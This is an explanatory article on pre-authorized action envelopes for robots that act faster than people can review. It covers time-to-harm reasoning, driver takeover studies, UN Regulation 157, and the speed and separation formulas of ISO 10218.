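# Pre-authorized action envelopes for robots that act faster than people can review

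## What is a pre-authorized action envelope, and when does a robot need one?

A pre-authorized action envelope is a set of limits on what a robot may do. People approve the limits before the robot starts, and software enforces them while it moves. Engineers rely on them when a robot acts too fast for anyone to approve each movement.

The ordinary case is an industrial arm working beside a person. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) hung a UR10e, a six-jointed factory arm, from a ceiling and ran it through pick-and-place work. A camera tracked 18 points on the body of a person nearby, and the controller recalculated the arm's motion 500 times a second. The researchers fixed a few numbers in advance rather than having anyone approve each calculation: the arm must stay 0.25 m from the person, it needs 0.15 s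 to react, and it brakes at 2.5 m/s². The conventional safety formula also assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. Together, these numbers give a speed limit that depends on distance. The arm may move toward the person at 1 m/s when they are 1.48 m apart, at about 0.56 m/s when they are 1 m apart, and hardly at all at half a metre.

The program that chooses a robot's next action from what it senses is its *policy*. Here the policy followed a planned path, but in many newer robots it is a trained neural network whose choices nobody can list beforehand. The *control loop* is the repeated cycle of sensing, choosing an action and moving. At 500 Hz, each cycle takes 2 milliseconds. The *action envelope* is the set of robot actions and states that people have approved in advance, together with the conditions under which the approval holds. For example, a limit of 1 m/s at 1.48 m is sound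 only while the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² and the camera can see the person. With a heavier load or a blocked lens, that limit is no longer safe.

### Three arrangements of human approval

A person can approve each action before the robot takes it, watch the robot act and intervene when something looks wrong, or approve limits beforehand and let the robot act within them.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by what happens if the human does nothing. Someone who approves each action is a "gate", because the process halts without them. Someone who watches is a "switch", because the process runs by default but they can divert it. Setting limits in advance is "anticipatory" involvement, which shapes what the machine may do later without intervening in individual decisions. Their example is a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its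 own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking is over before the driver could correct it, but the driver still has some influence if they can adjust the trigger distance or the sensitivity beforehand.

So one machine can use all three arrangements at once, for decisions made at different speeds. A worker can approve the arm's next job and a supervisor can watch the arm during the shift, while only the limits govern what it does in the next 2 milliseconds.

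For the anticipatory kind, Baum and Laux require that people be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They treat a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as ordinary design. That seems right for robots too. A steel end stop bolted to a rail restricts motion, but it doesn't give anyone continuing authority over the machine.

Older terms place the human in, on or over the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. An action envelope is tighter than an objective such as "move 200 boxes an hour." It sets limits that software can check on every cycle, such as "stay under 1 m/s within 1.48 m of a person." According to the same work, people who approve each decision start rubber-stamping once the volume rises, and those who review aggregates catch harm to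 individuals late.

### The time-to-harm test

Live review can protect someone only if the whole chain of events, from noticing the danger to the robot standing still, finishes before the harm occurs:

perception + decision + movement + communication + stopping < time to harm

Perception is the time the reviewer needs to notice the problem, and movement is the time they need to reach the button. Communication is the time the signal takes to reach the motors. Stopping is the time the robot takes to come to rest once the brakes engage.

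Suppose an arm is moving at 1 m/s toward a person 3 m away who is walking toward it at 1.6 m/s. The gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so they meet after about 1.15 s. This example assumes that a reviewer needs two seconds to see the danger, decide and press a stop button. Two seconds is a round number chosen for the arithmetic, not a result from the studies that have timed drivers and stop-button presses. The arm's stopping time comes from the UR10e experiment: 0.15 s for the command to take effect, then 0.4 s to brake from 1 m/s.

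| Who triggers the stop | Time until the arm is at rest | Arm travels | Person walks | Gap needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.55 s | 0.35 m | 0.88 m | 1.23 m |
| Reviewer (assumed 2 s) | 2.55 s | 2.35 m | 4.08 m | 6.43 m |

Software stops the arm with 1.77 m to spare. With the reviewer, the control loop has run about 575 times when the arm and the person meet, and the reviewer is still 0.85 s from pressing the button. Including the 0.25 m margin, a workplace that relied on this reviewer would need almost 6.7 m of clear floor.

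Approving each command separately is even less feasible. One second of motion contains 500 commands, so a reviewer who spent two seconds on each would need nearly 17 minutes to approve them all.

However, if the person stands still a metre from the arm, the same reviewer can stop it with 0.25 m to spare as long as it moves no faster than about 0.34 m/s. Slowing the robot is therefore an alternative to an envelope, but it reduces output and does little to protect someone who walks toward the arm.

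A person can stop a dangerous action only if every step works, from noticing the danger to carrying out the correction. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the instructor, watching from his own aircraft, judged the dive correctly and three times radioed the order to recover, but the only person who could act on it was unconscious. At the moment of the third call, an automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

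Replacing the human reviewer with a language model doesn't obviously help. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports median times of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds per command for three cloud models in a benchmark on directing humanoid robots, and 1.26 seconds for a small model running on a local graphics card. The models were lightweight and already old by late 2026, and the cloud times include tool calls and rate-limit waits, so faster setups surely exist. But 1.26 seconds is about 600 cycles of a 500 Hz loop. The paper recommends leaving time-critical limits to deterministic monitors on the robot and using the language model only for decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

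Other industries settled on the same test long ago. In the process industries, EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines the term as the time between an alarm and the moment when action is needed to prevent the consequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question for reactors in 1978. Its *Item B-17* proposed a time criterion for operators' safety actions, including when automatic actuation must replace them. NRC analysts assumed that trained operators under short-term stress would fail about once in 100 demands and automatic controls about once in 10,000, but they called the uncertainties very large. The NRC closed the item in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, plant simulators, new emergency procedures and individual plant examinations had dealt with the concern. A nuclear industry standard, ANS-58.8, does set time requirements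 for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system must, according to the catalogue GlobalSpec.

NRC guidance on manual actions during fires requires plants to show that there is enough time through timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible. Robot builders could adopt the same requirement. Someone would then have to time reviewers working with the actual arm, rather than assume two seconds as above.

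### When failing the test calls for an envelope

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) similarly compares the time available for a software security decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the time available is shorter, Ghanem allows two options: a "pre-authorised action envelope" set by an accountable person, or no automation of that action. A robot's owner can also slow the machine down, an option that a defender under cyberattack usually lacks.

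Ghanem's envelopes are hard to carry over to robots because they contain actions that the organisation can undo soon enough to tolerate a mistake, such as blocking a network address for an hour. A robot near people can cause injuries that nobody can undo, such as a crushed hand. Ghanem's detailed rules also accept a strong independent check on the action in place of reversibility, and an envelope for a robot near people has to rely on that check. The envelope must prevent harm rather than correct it afterwards, so its safety depends mostly on how good the check is.

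A robot that fails the time test does not necessarily need an envelope. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a supervising safety layer where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can exhaustively verify the main one. The layer adds cost, parts that can fail, and targets for an attacker. A fenced, single-speed conveyor, for example, does not need an elaborate envelope. The case for an envelope is strongest when a robot can hurt someone, acts faster than people can review, and runs on a policy too complex to check in full.

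### Who does what

People set the limits, and software checks each proposed action against them, then allows, changes or replaces it. Afterwards, people inspect the records and, if necessary, revise the limits or withdraw the approval. In Ghanem's version, a named owner is accountable for the envelope, a supervisor audits a sample of the machine's actions, and people decide on any change to the envelope.

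European law already contains much of this arrangement. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machinery and takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It prohibits machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

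These rules deliberately include only a small role for a person supervising in real time. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may start it, stop it, or send it to a safe position and state. The machine must still perform its own safety functions while following those orders. Emergency stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

The Regulation also requires machines to be able to record safety-related decisions, keeping the records for a year, and to log interventions and safety-software versions for five years. Both sets of records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms. This purpose is narrower than the routine audit Ghanem wants, and a site that kept only the legal minimum could go a long time without anybody reading the data. A clear division of labour also does not settle whether the people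 who approve limits have real authority over the robot.

### Other names for similar things

"Pre-authorized action envelope" is a descriptive label; robotics has no standard term for the whole arrangement, though neighbouring fields have names for parts of it. In factory safety, a *protective field* is a zone that a scanner monitors, and the machine slows or stops when someone enters it. For automated cars, an *operational design domain* is the range of roads, speeds and weather that the builders designed the system to handle. It corresponds more to the conditions of an approval than to the permitted actions. In surgical robotics, a *virtual fixture* is a software boundary or guide that restricts where the tool can go.

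The closest term to "action envelope", and the most misleading, is an aircraft's *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads the aircraft can sustain. These limits are physical, and permission becomes relevant only when designers add software, known as flight envelope protection, to keep the aircraft within them.

The software that enforces the envelope has even more names. Hobbs and colleagues list several, including safety filtering, sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking, and note that engineers in different areas have independently reinvented the idea.

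### What an envelope cannot do

A robot can stay inside its limits and still do its job badly. Hobbs and colleagues define safety as freedom from harm and reliability as freedom from errors and failures. By these definitions, a robot that puts every box on the wrong shelf without causing harm is safe but unreliable.

The UR10e study shows that controllers with the same separation requirement can differ widely in how well they do the task. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of work, a little over four hours, with three controllers that all aimed to keep the required separation. The conventional speed limiter reached every waypoint on the path but held the arm to 15% of its planned pace, and it finished 41 laps. A controller that was free to move around the person finished 994 laps but reached only 63% of the waypoints. The third controller, which could slow down and also deviate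 a little, finished 789 laps and reached 93% of them. These differences would not appear in a record of only whether the robot respected its separation limit.

Approval also does not guarantee that the robot will stay inside the envelope. In the physical tests, the arm was sometimes still moving toward the person when the separation had fallen below the permitted minimum, because the person had moved faster than the controller predicted and the arm could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would presumably reduce the number of laps the arm completes.

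The harder problem is writing the limits at all. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of fuel injectors, which run too quickly for human oversight but which engineers control safely with limits programmed in advance. This works because an injector has a narrow job and engineers can describe every situation it will meet. Manheim and Homewood argue that nobody can design adequate limits of this kind where the context changes or the scope of action is open. A caged factory arm is much like the injector, but a household robot that takes spoken requests is very different, and its pre-approved limits can cover only the situations somebody thought to describe.

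## How quickly can drivers take back control from an automated car?

Well over a hundred studies have timed drivers taking back control from automated cars, so this figure doesn't have to be assumed, as the reviewer's two seconds was. A typical driver touches the controls two or three seconds after the car's alert, but some take several times longer, and the danger often keeps growing briefly after the driver takes over. A car that lets its driver stop watching the road must therefore keep driving while it waits for a response, and stop by itself if none comes.

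### Supervising drivers and disengaged drivers

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In a Level 2 car, software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. United Nations rules for these assistance systems hold the driver responsible at all times. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may watch a film until the car signals them to take back control.

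When a Level 3 car requests that the driver take over, *takeover time* is the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Researchers usually count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. The *time budget* is the time between the request and the point where the driver must be in control. At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 m during a 7 s budget. Drivers of Level 2 cars often intervene without a request, so many of their interventions have no takeover time in this sense.

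*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers to the driver. It excludes studies that measure takeover time only until the driver's hands return to the wheel. That movement is close to a reflex, and earlier experiments found that it takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones.

### How long drivers take

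Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 takeover cases in 2019. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an average of 2.72 s. A car at 130 km/h travels 98 m in 2.72 s and 715 m in 19.79 s.

Some of the variation in takeover times comes from the situation. Körber and colleagues found that dense traffic added about a second, with young drivers who had no other task taking 3.52 s instead of 2.58 s. A phone conversation added little, and older drivers were no slower than young ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where drivers had been reading, older drivers took longer than younger ones (4.33 s against 3.61 s). The type of alert also matters a little. Yoon and colleagues' participants, who were watching a video, took 2.42 s after a visual signal alone and 1.88 s when vibration accompanied it. In all three experiments, though, the standard deviation within a group was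 between 0.8 s and 1.8 s, which is about as large as, or larger than, any of these effects.

Takeover times from real cars can look much shorter than those from driving simulators, where much of this research takes place. Favarò and colleagues gathered 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 s to 3.10 s across manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 s from these data, and they take the gap between that and 2.72 s as a warning about applying simulator results to the road. The warning seems fair, but the two sets of data probably also differ in who was driving and what went wrong, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator.

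Drivers can take far longer when the handover is not urgent. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton reported times from 1.9 s to 25.7 s for such handovers and argued that researchers should publish whole distributions instead of averages, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026).

### Why the average is the wrong design figure

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers clustered near the fast end and a long tail of slow ones. A time budget set at the mean would be too short for everyone in that tail and for many others.

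Li's older readers, for example, took 4.33 s on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common right-skewed shape, half of them would respond within 4.0 s, but 42% would miss a budget equal to the mean. One in twenty would need more than 7.8 s. About one in twelve would not have touched the controls within 7 s, a budget experimenters commonly give distracted drivers.

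A workable time budget also has to include time after the driver's first input, which Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer. They compared the budgets that earlier studies recommended, mostly between 5 and 15 s, with the takeover times in those studies. The takeover took 2.65 s on average and the buffer was 6.00 s, so the buffer made up most of the budget.

Even 6 s may be too low. In eight of the eleven studies compared, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one. Those who tested 4 s and 7 s recommended 7 s, for example, and those who went up to 15 s recommended 15 s. Such an experiment can show that a budget is too short, but it can't find the best one unless it also includes budgets that are too long.

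Liang and colleagues think a budget can be too long. They propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows past the takeover time, reaching a peak and then slowly declining. Nobody has measured this curve, and they present it as a hypothesis to test in simulators. They attribute the decline mainly to inefficiency and discomfort, and expect safety to stay roughly level. However, a driver who gets a request long before any problem is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Still, a budget that is too short can end in a collision, so a designer whose main concern is injury has good reason to err on the long side.

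Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study took 2.07 s with a 3-second budget and 3.47 s with an 11-second one, so takeover time depends partly on the budget the system gives. Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. That could work well for most people, but a system that mistakes a slow driver for a fast one would give that driver too little time.

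### Touching the controls is not regaining control

A wheel angle of 2 degrees shows that a driver has begun to steer, but not that they have understood the traffic or that the car is any safer. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given 7 seconds to take over did so in under 3 seconds on average, but still had a poor grasp of the situation around them.

Wang and Zhou studied what happens to the car itself during a takeover. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from assistance systems on ordinary roads, across 99 vehicle models. Each clip runs from 10 s before the system disengages to 10 s after. The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driving-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the clips, the factory system drove and openpilot only logged data. Openpilot controlled the car in the rest.

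Many takeovers happen because the driver wants to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, not because of danger. Wang and Zhou excluded these and kept 6,206 events in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle. They reviewed each of these events by hand.

The main measure is *time-to-collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 m behind another and gaining on it at 5 m/s has a time-to-collision of 6 s. In 2,031 events the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The share was almost the same, 78.4%, in the 994 events where the car followed the same vehicle for the full five seconds, so a change of lead vehicle doesn't explain the result.

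This is unsurprising, because without braking, time-to-collision falls by one second every second. Wang and Zhou show that it rises only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds the closing speed squared, divided by the gap. In the 30 m example, that is 25/30, or about 0.83 m/s². Until the driver brakes that hard, time-to-collision keeps falling even though the driver has full control.

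For events that involved braking, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after disengagement. That figure comes from an averaged curve and is not a driver reaction time. Of the drivers who braked or steered, 65.6% had started before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Wang and Zhou considered a conflict over once, for at least a second, the gap had stopped closing or time-to-collision had returned to its earlier level. They estimate that the closing events lasted a median of 2.1 s, with about a quarter unresolved after five seconds.

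Drivers tend to intervene because a conflict is already developing, so the 78.5% doesn't mean that taking over made things worse. Nobody knows how these events would have gone had the assistance stayed on. Wang and Zhou found some evidence that the conflict prompts the takeover. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 of the takeovers and used it to estimate how a person would have handled the approach before each one. Disengagement was more likely when the assisted car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than a person would have, according to the model. The effect was real but did little to help predict individual takeovers.

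The sample is also limited because part of it comes from volunteers who own openpilot equipment, and some drivers contributed many more clips than others. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets agreed 79.4% of the time, so the distinction between a planned manoeuvre and an ordinary takeover is somewhat uncertain. The most important limit is that these are Level 2 takeovers, many of which followed no request, and the drivers were supposed to be watching the road already. A Level 3 driver who had been watching a film would be less aware of the road, but the car would keep driving until they responded, so we can't infer from these percentages whether Level 3 drivers would do better or worse.

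Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical events, including 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle was plainly relevant on the video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The recordings can't show whether the factory system made the same mistake. If it did, relying on takeover requests would not have helped, because a system can't issue one for an obstacle it hasn't detected.

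### What the car must do while it waits

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane without supervision on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

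The Regulation calls the request a *transition demand*. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic procedure that stops it in the safest place it can reach. The distances in the table are for a car that holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre starts and then brakes at 4 m/s², the deceleration that manufacturers must aim not to exceed under the Regulation.

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does | Distance covered |
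|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with sound or vibration, switches off films on its displays and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to rest | 524 m |

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre before the exit. For roadworks or a fallen load, the demand must come as soon as the car detects the problem. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

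On the same lognormal assumption, ten seconds would still be too short for about one in eighty of the older drivers who were reading in Li's study. But the car stops whether or not the driver responds, so preventing a crash no longer depends on a fast response. The exact figure therefore matters less than it would if the car simply stopped steering.

Some collisions develop too quickly for a driver to take over. Suppose another vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower than the automated car. The Regulation requires the car to avoid the collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s and the time-to-collision when it cuts in is more than 1.18 s. That is less than half the average takeover time, so a driver would fail the time-to-harm test. The car has to brake by itself, as hard as necessary, and may delay handing over control until the risk of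 collision has passed.

Under the Regulation, a driver can take over during a transition demand by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel alone is enough only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. Looking at the road doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation, but it is a better test than a hand on the wheel. Emergency braking and stability control must remain available after the handover, so these systems cover at least part of the period in which Wang and Zhou saw margins shrink.

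These timings appear to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page in a database of vehicle rules, lists later supplements up to 2025, and none of its summaries mentions a change to the timings.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An official expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. There are two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describe an approach that relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and instead requires manufacturers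 to argue that the system is safe, show that they manage safety properly, and monitor and report on the cars in use.

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, the new rules separate features that need a person to fall back on from those that don't. If a feature needs such a person, the system must check that they are ready before it hands over control, and the car must bring itself to a safer condition if they don't respond. During drafting, SAE proposed guidance under which both kinds of feature must aim to stop the car in a safe place once it leaves the conditions it was built for (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

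### Robots whose supervisor is somewhere else

Cars under Regulation 157 can rely on a driver to take over because the regulation requires one to be present and available. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver and, after at most 15 s of warning, issue a transition demand.

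A robot's supervisor may be in another room and see the robot only through its cameras. They have to notice the alert, find out which robot sent it, open the right video feed and work out what has gone wrong before they can do anything useful. A driver behind the wheel skips most of these steps. The driver figures are therefore more plausible as the least time a remote supervisor would need than as an estimate of the usual time. None of the driving experiments measured remote supervisors.

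A supervisor may also be busy with another machine. Suppose one person looks after ten robots, each robot asks for help about once an hour at random, and each request takes two minutes. The supervisor is then occupied for 20 minutes of every hour, so about a third of requests arrive while they are helping another robot. Having fewer requests or fewer robots per person would shorten this wait, while reacting faster would shorten it only slightly.

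The structure of the car rules transfers to other robots better than the numbers do. A site could make an available supervisor a condition of the action envelope, so that the robot slows or stops when nobody has recently shown that they are there. It could also time its own supervisors in trials, base the robot's waiting time on the slower responses, and decide beforehand what the robot does if nobody responds in time. Supervisors who rarely get a request may not stay ready for one, but that is a separate problem, and part of the question of how much authority they really keep.

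Many robots can stop more safely than cars can. A car that halts in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, which is a good reason for Regulation 157 to give the driver ten seconds to respond first. A wheeled warehouse robot can usually stop where it is and then request help, so it hardly matters whether the supervisor takes three seconds or three minutes. But a two-legged robot may fall if its motors cut out in mid-step, and an arm holding a pan of hot oil over someone can't safely let go. Such robots need a backup controller that brings them to a safe condition before anyone responds.

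The ADAS-TO results are a reason to keep the speed and distance limits active while a supervisor takes over a moving robot. The supervisor's first command may come while the robot is still approaching somebody, and it may be too weak or wrong. Restarting a stopped robot is easier for the supervisor. A car that has finished a minimum risk manoeuvre is not allowed to move off without manual input, and a similar rule for robots would give the supervisor time to look around before the robot moves again.

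## How do factory robots work near people without relying on human reactions?

A factory robot that shares a workspace with people either slows down and stops before anyone can reach it, or moves gently enough that a collision should not injure them. Neither method requires the person to notice the danger. An older rule relied on human reactions by limiting the arm to 25 cm/s, a speed at which someone standing beside it was supposed to have time to press a stop button. That limit is still in the international standard for industrial robots.

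### Stopping a robot by hand

Programmers often teach a robot its task by standing next to it and moving the arm from point to point with a handheld controller called a teach pendant. If they press the wrong button, the arm may move toward them.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton's *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) describes a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues. Subjects pressed a button that should have raised a robot arm, but the arm moved toward them instead. On average, they hit the stop button 0.53 s after the arm started moving. Two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 s, in which time an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels just under 20 cm. A programmer's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the arm, so the experiment supported a maximum speed of 14 cm/s while a person is teaching the robot, a limit the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association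 endorsed.

That leaves almost no margin at the near end of the range. The calculation covers only the time until the subject presses the button, and the arm keeps moving after that. With the UR10e's 0.15 s delay and braking of 2.5 m/s², an arm at 14 cm/s would travel another 2.5 cm and pass the 20 cm mark. Some people would also take longer than 1.42 s to respond. The standard deviation, about 0.45 s, is so large compared with the mean that the response times must have been right-skewed, as drivers' takeover times are. If the response times were lognormally distributed, about one in 23 would be longer than 1.42 s.

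Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved to a target and back 20 to 30 times, and on three randomly chosen movements it continued past the target. The men had to hit an emergency button when it did. At 15 cm/s, they reacted in about 0.40 s and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm/s, they reacted in about 0.25 s because a fast overrun is easier to see, but the arm still overran by 10.9 cm, about 80% farther.

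They called the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary", and they were probably right about how it was chosen. But their results give little reason to prefer 15 cm/s, since the overrun was only about 1.5 cm longer at 25 cm/s. The men had also practised and were watching for an overrun they knew would come. A programmer who has worked beside the same arm for months without incident would probably react more slowly.

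In *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot*, Beauchamp (1989) came closer to working conditions by giving five students and four industrial workers a task to do while they monitored the arm. The arm travelled further before they responded when the task was demanding, the light was very dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 cm/s for work near a robot that has no dead-man switch, a switch that stops the robot when the person lets go.

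Quick reactions don't protect a worker who decides not to press the stop button. In Helander and colleagues' model, a worker can get hurt by responding too late or by wrongly judging a dangerous movement to be harmless. The second becomes more likely when stopping the robot has a downside. For example, a worker under pressure to keep the production line moving will wait for stronger evidence before pressing the button. Reaching the button also takes time. The model's formula gives 0.22 to 0.37 s for a hand 40 cm from a button 5 cm wide.

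### The 25 cm/s limit today

The standard is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers its integration into a working cell. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), EU authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies under the old Machinery Directive, which ends on 20 January 2027. The Commission's list of standards ends on the same date, so ISO 10218 will need a new listing under the Machinery Regulation.

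The standard's reduced-speed limit is higher than both 14 and 17 cm/s. Every robot application must have a function that holds the arm to 250 mm/s (25 cm/s) or less, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee. In 1987, Etherton, one of Helander's co-authors, had described 25 cm/s in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react. By Sugimoto's slow-response figure of 1.42 s, people could not always react in time, because the arm would travel 35.5 cm before they responded, which is probably more than the distance between the arm and the programmer's face.

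Two other protections make the higher limit easier to defend. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), which is based on a draft of the standard, explains that the control system now has to monitor the speed in manual mode, at least for all but the weakest robots. Programmers also commonly hold a three-position enabling switch. The arm moves only while they keep the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they let go or squeeze hard. A startled person is likely to do one or the other, so they don't have to find a button. However, Sugimoto's and Helander's subjects pressed buttons, so their results don't show how much time such a switch saves.

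The 250 mm/s limit still confuses people who build robot cells. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on a robot maker's user forum, someone asks whether it also applies to a robot that works unfenced beside people. It probably doesn't. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition treats reduced speed and monitored speed as separate functions and caps only reduced speed at 250 mm/s. A robot that shares space with people during production can go faster if it limits its speed by distance or contact force instead.

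### Keeping a safe distance

*Speed and separation monitoring* means slowing or stopping a robot so that it comes to rest before a person can reach it. ISO described the method in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of the standard absorbed most of that specification, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the formulas for the separation distance are now binding.

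The distance follows from four steps. Suppose an arm is moving toward a person at speed v.

The sensors and controller take time t to detect a person and begin braking. Until then, the arm keeps moving at its full speed v and travels a distance of v·t.

The brakes then slow the arm at a constant rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds, and the average speed during that time is v/2, so the arm covers another v²/(2a).

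Meanwhile, the person walks toward the arm at speed v_h for t + v/a seconds, covering a distance of v_h(t + v/a).

Finally, a margin C allows for errors in measurement and for how far a hand can reach before the sensor picks it up. The sum is the distance R at which the arm has to start reacting:

R = v·t + v_h(t + v/a) + v²/2a + C

The table uses the UR10e's values: v = 1 m/s, v_h = 1.6 m/s, t = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and C = 0.25 m. The last column adds Sugimoto's 1.42 s to t, as if a person had to press a button before the arm began to brake.

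| Part of the distance | Software stops the arm | A person stops the arm (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves before braking, v·t | 0.15 m | 1.57 m |
| Arm brakes, v²/2a | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Person walks, v_h(t + v/a) | 0.88 m | 3.15 m |
| Margin, C | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Separation needed, R | 1.48 m | 5.17 m |

The 5.17 m figure is an illustration, not a design figure. Sugimoto's subjects held the control in their hands and were looking at an arm close by, while a worker crossing a factory floor may be looking elsewhere. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance, because the arm and the person are both moving. With the human reaction included, the arm could not move toward anyone less than 2.76 m away, however slowly, compared with 0.49 m for software alone.

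The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the arm and never reacts, so if they notice the arm and step back, that only adds to the safety margin.

A controller usually needs the formula the other way round, to find how fast the arm may move at the current distance S. Setting R equal to S and solving for v gives

v = √(v_h² + (a·t)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·t − v_h

Parma and colleagues used this equation for the conventional speed limiter in their tests. It also gives the earlier figure of 0.56 m/s at a distance of 1 m.

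The 1.6 m/s is a fixed value used for systems that can't measure how fast people are moving, and it rises to 2.0 m/s when the person is within half a metre (Bricher and Müller, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, 2025). The delay t depends on the equipment, so the designer has to find it for each cell. Bricher and Müller measured it by having the robot controller flash a light bulb in front of the camera and timing how long the robot took to slow down. They repeated this for 300 s with each of their image-recognition programs. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to process almost two full pictures before it responded. The designer needs to use the longest delay because a person can step forward at any moment.

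The braking rate comes from measurements of the robot. If a robot has no built-in function to limit its stopping time or distance, the standard requires stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of its maximum speed, load and reach. Overestimating the braking rate is dangerous. If the UR10e braked at half the assumed rate, perhaps because of a heavy load, it would need 2.32 m instead of 1.48 m.

### Allowing contact but limiting its force

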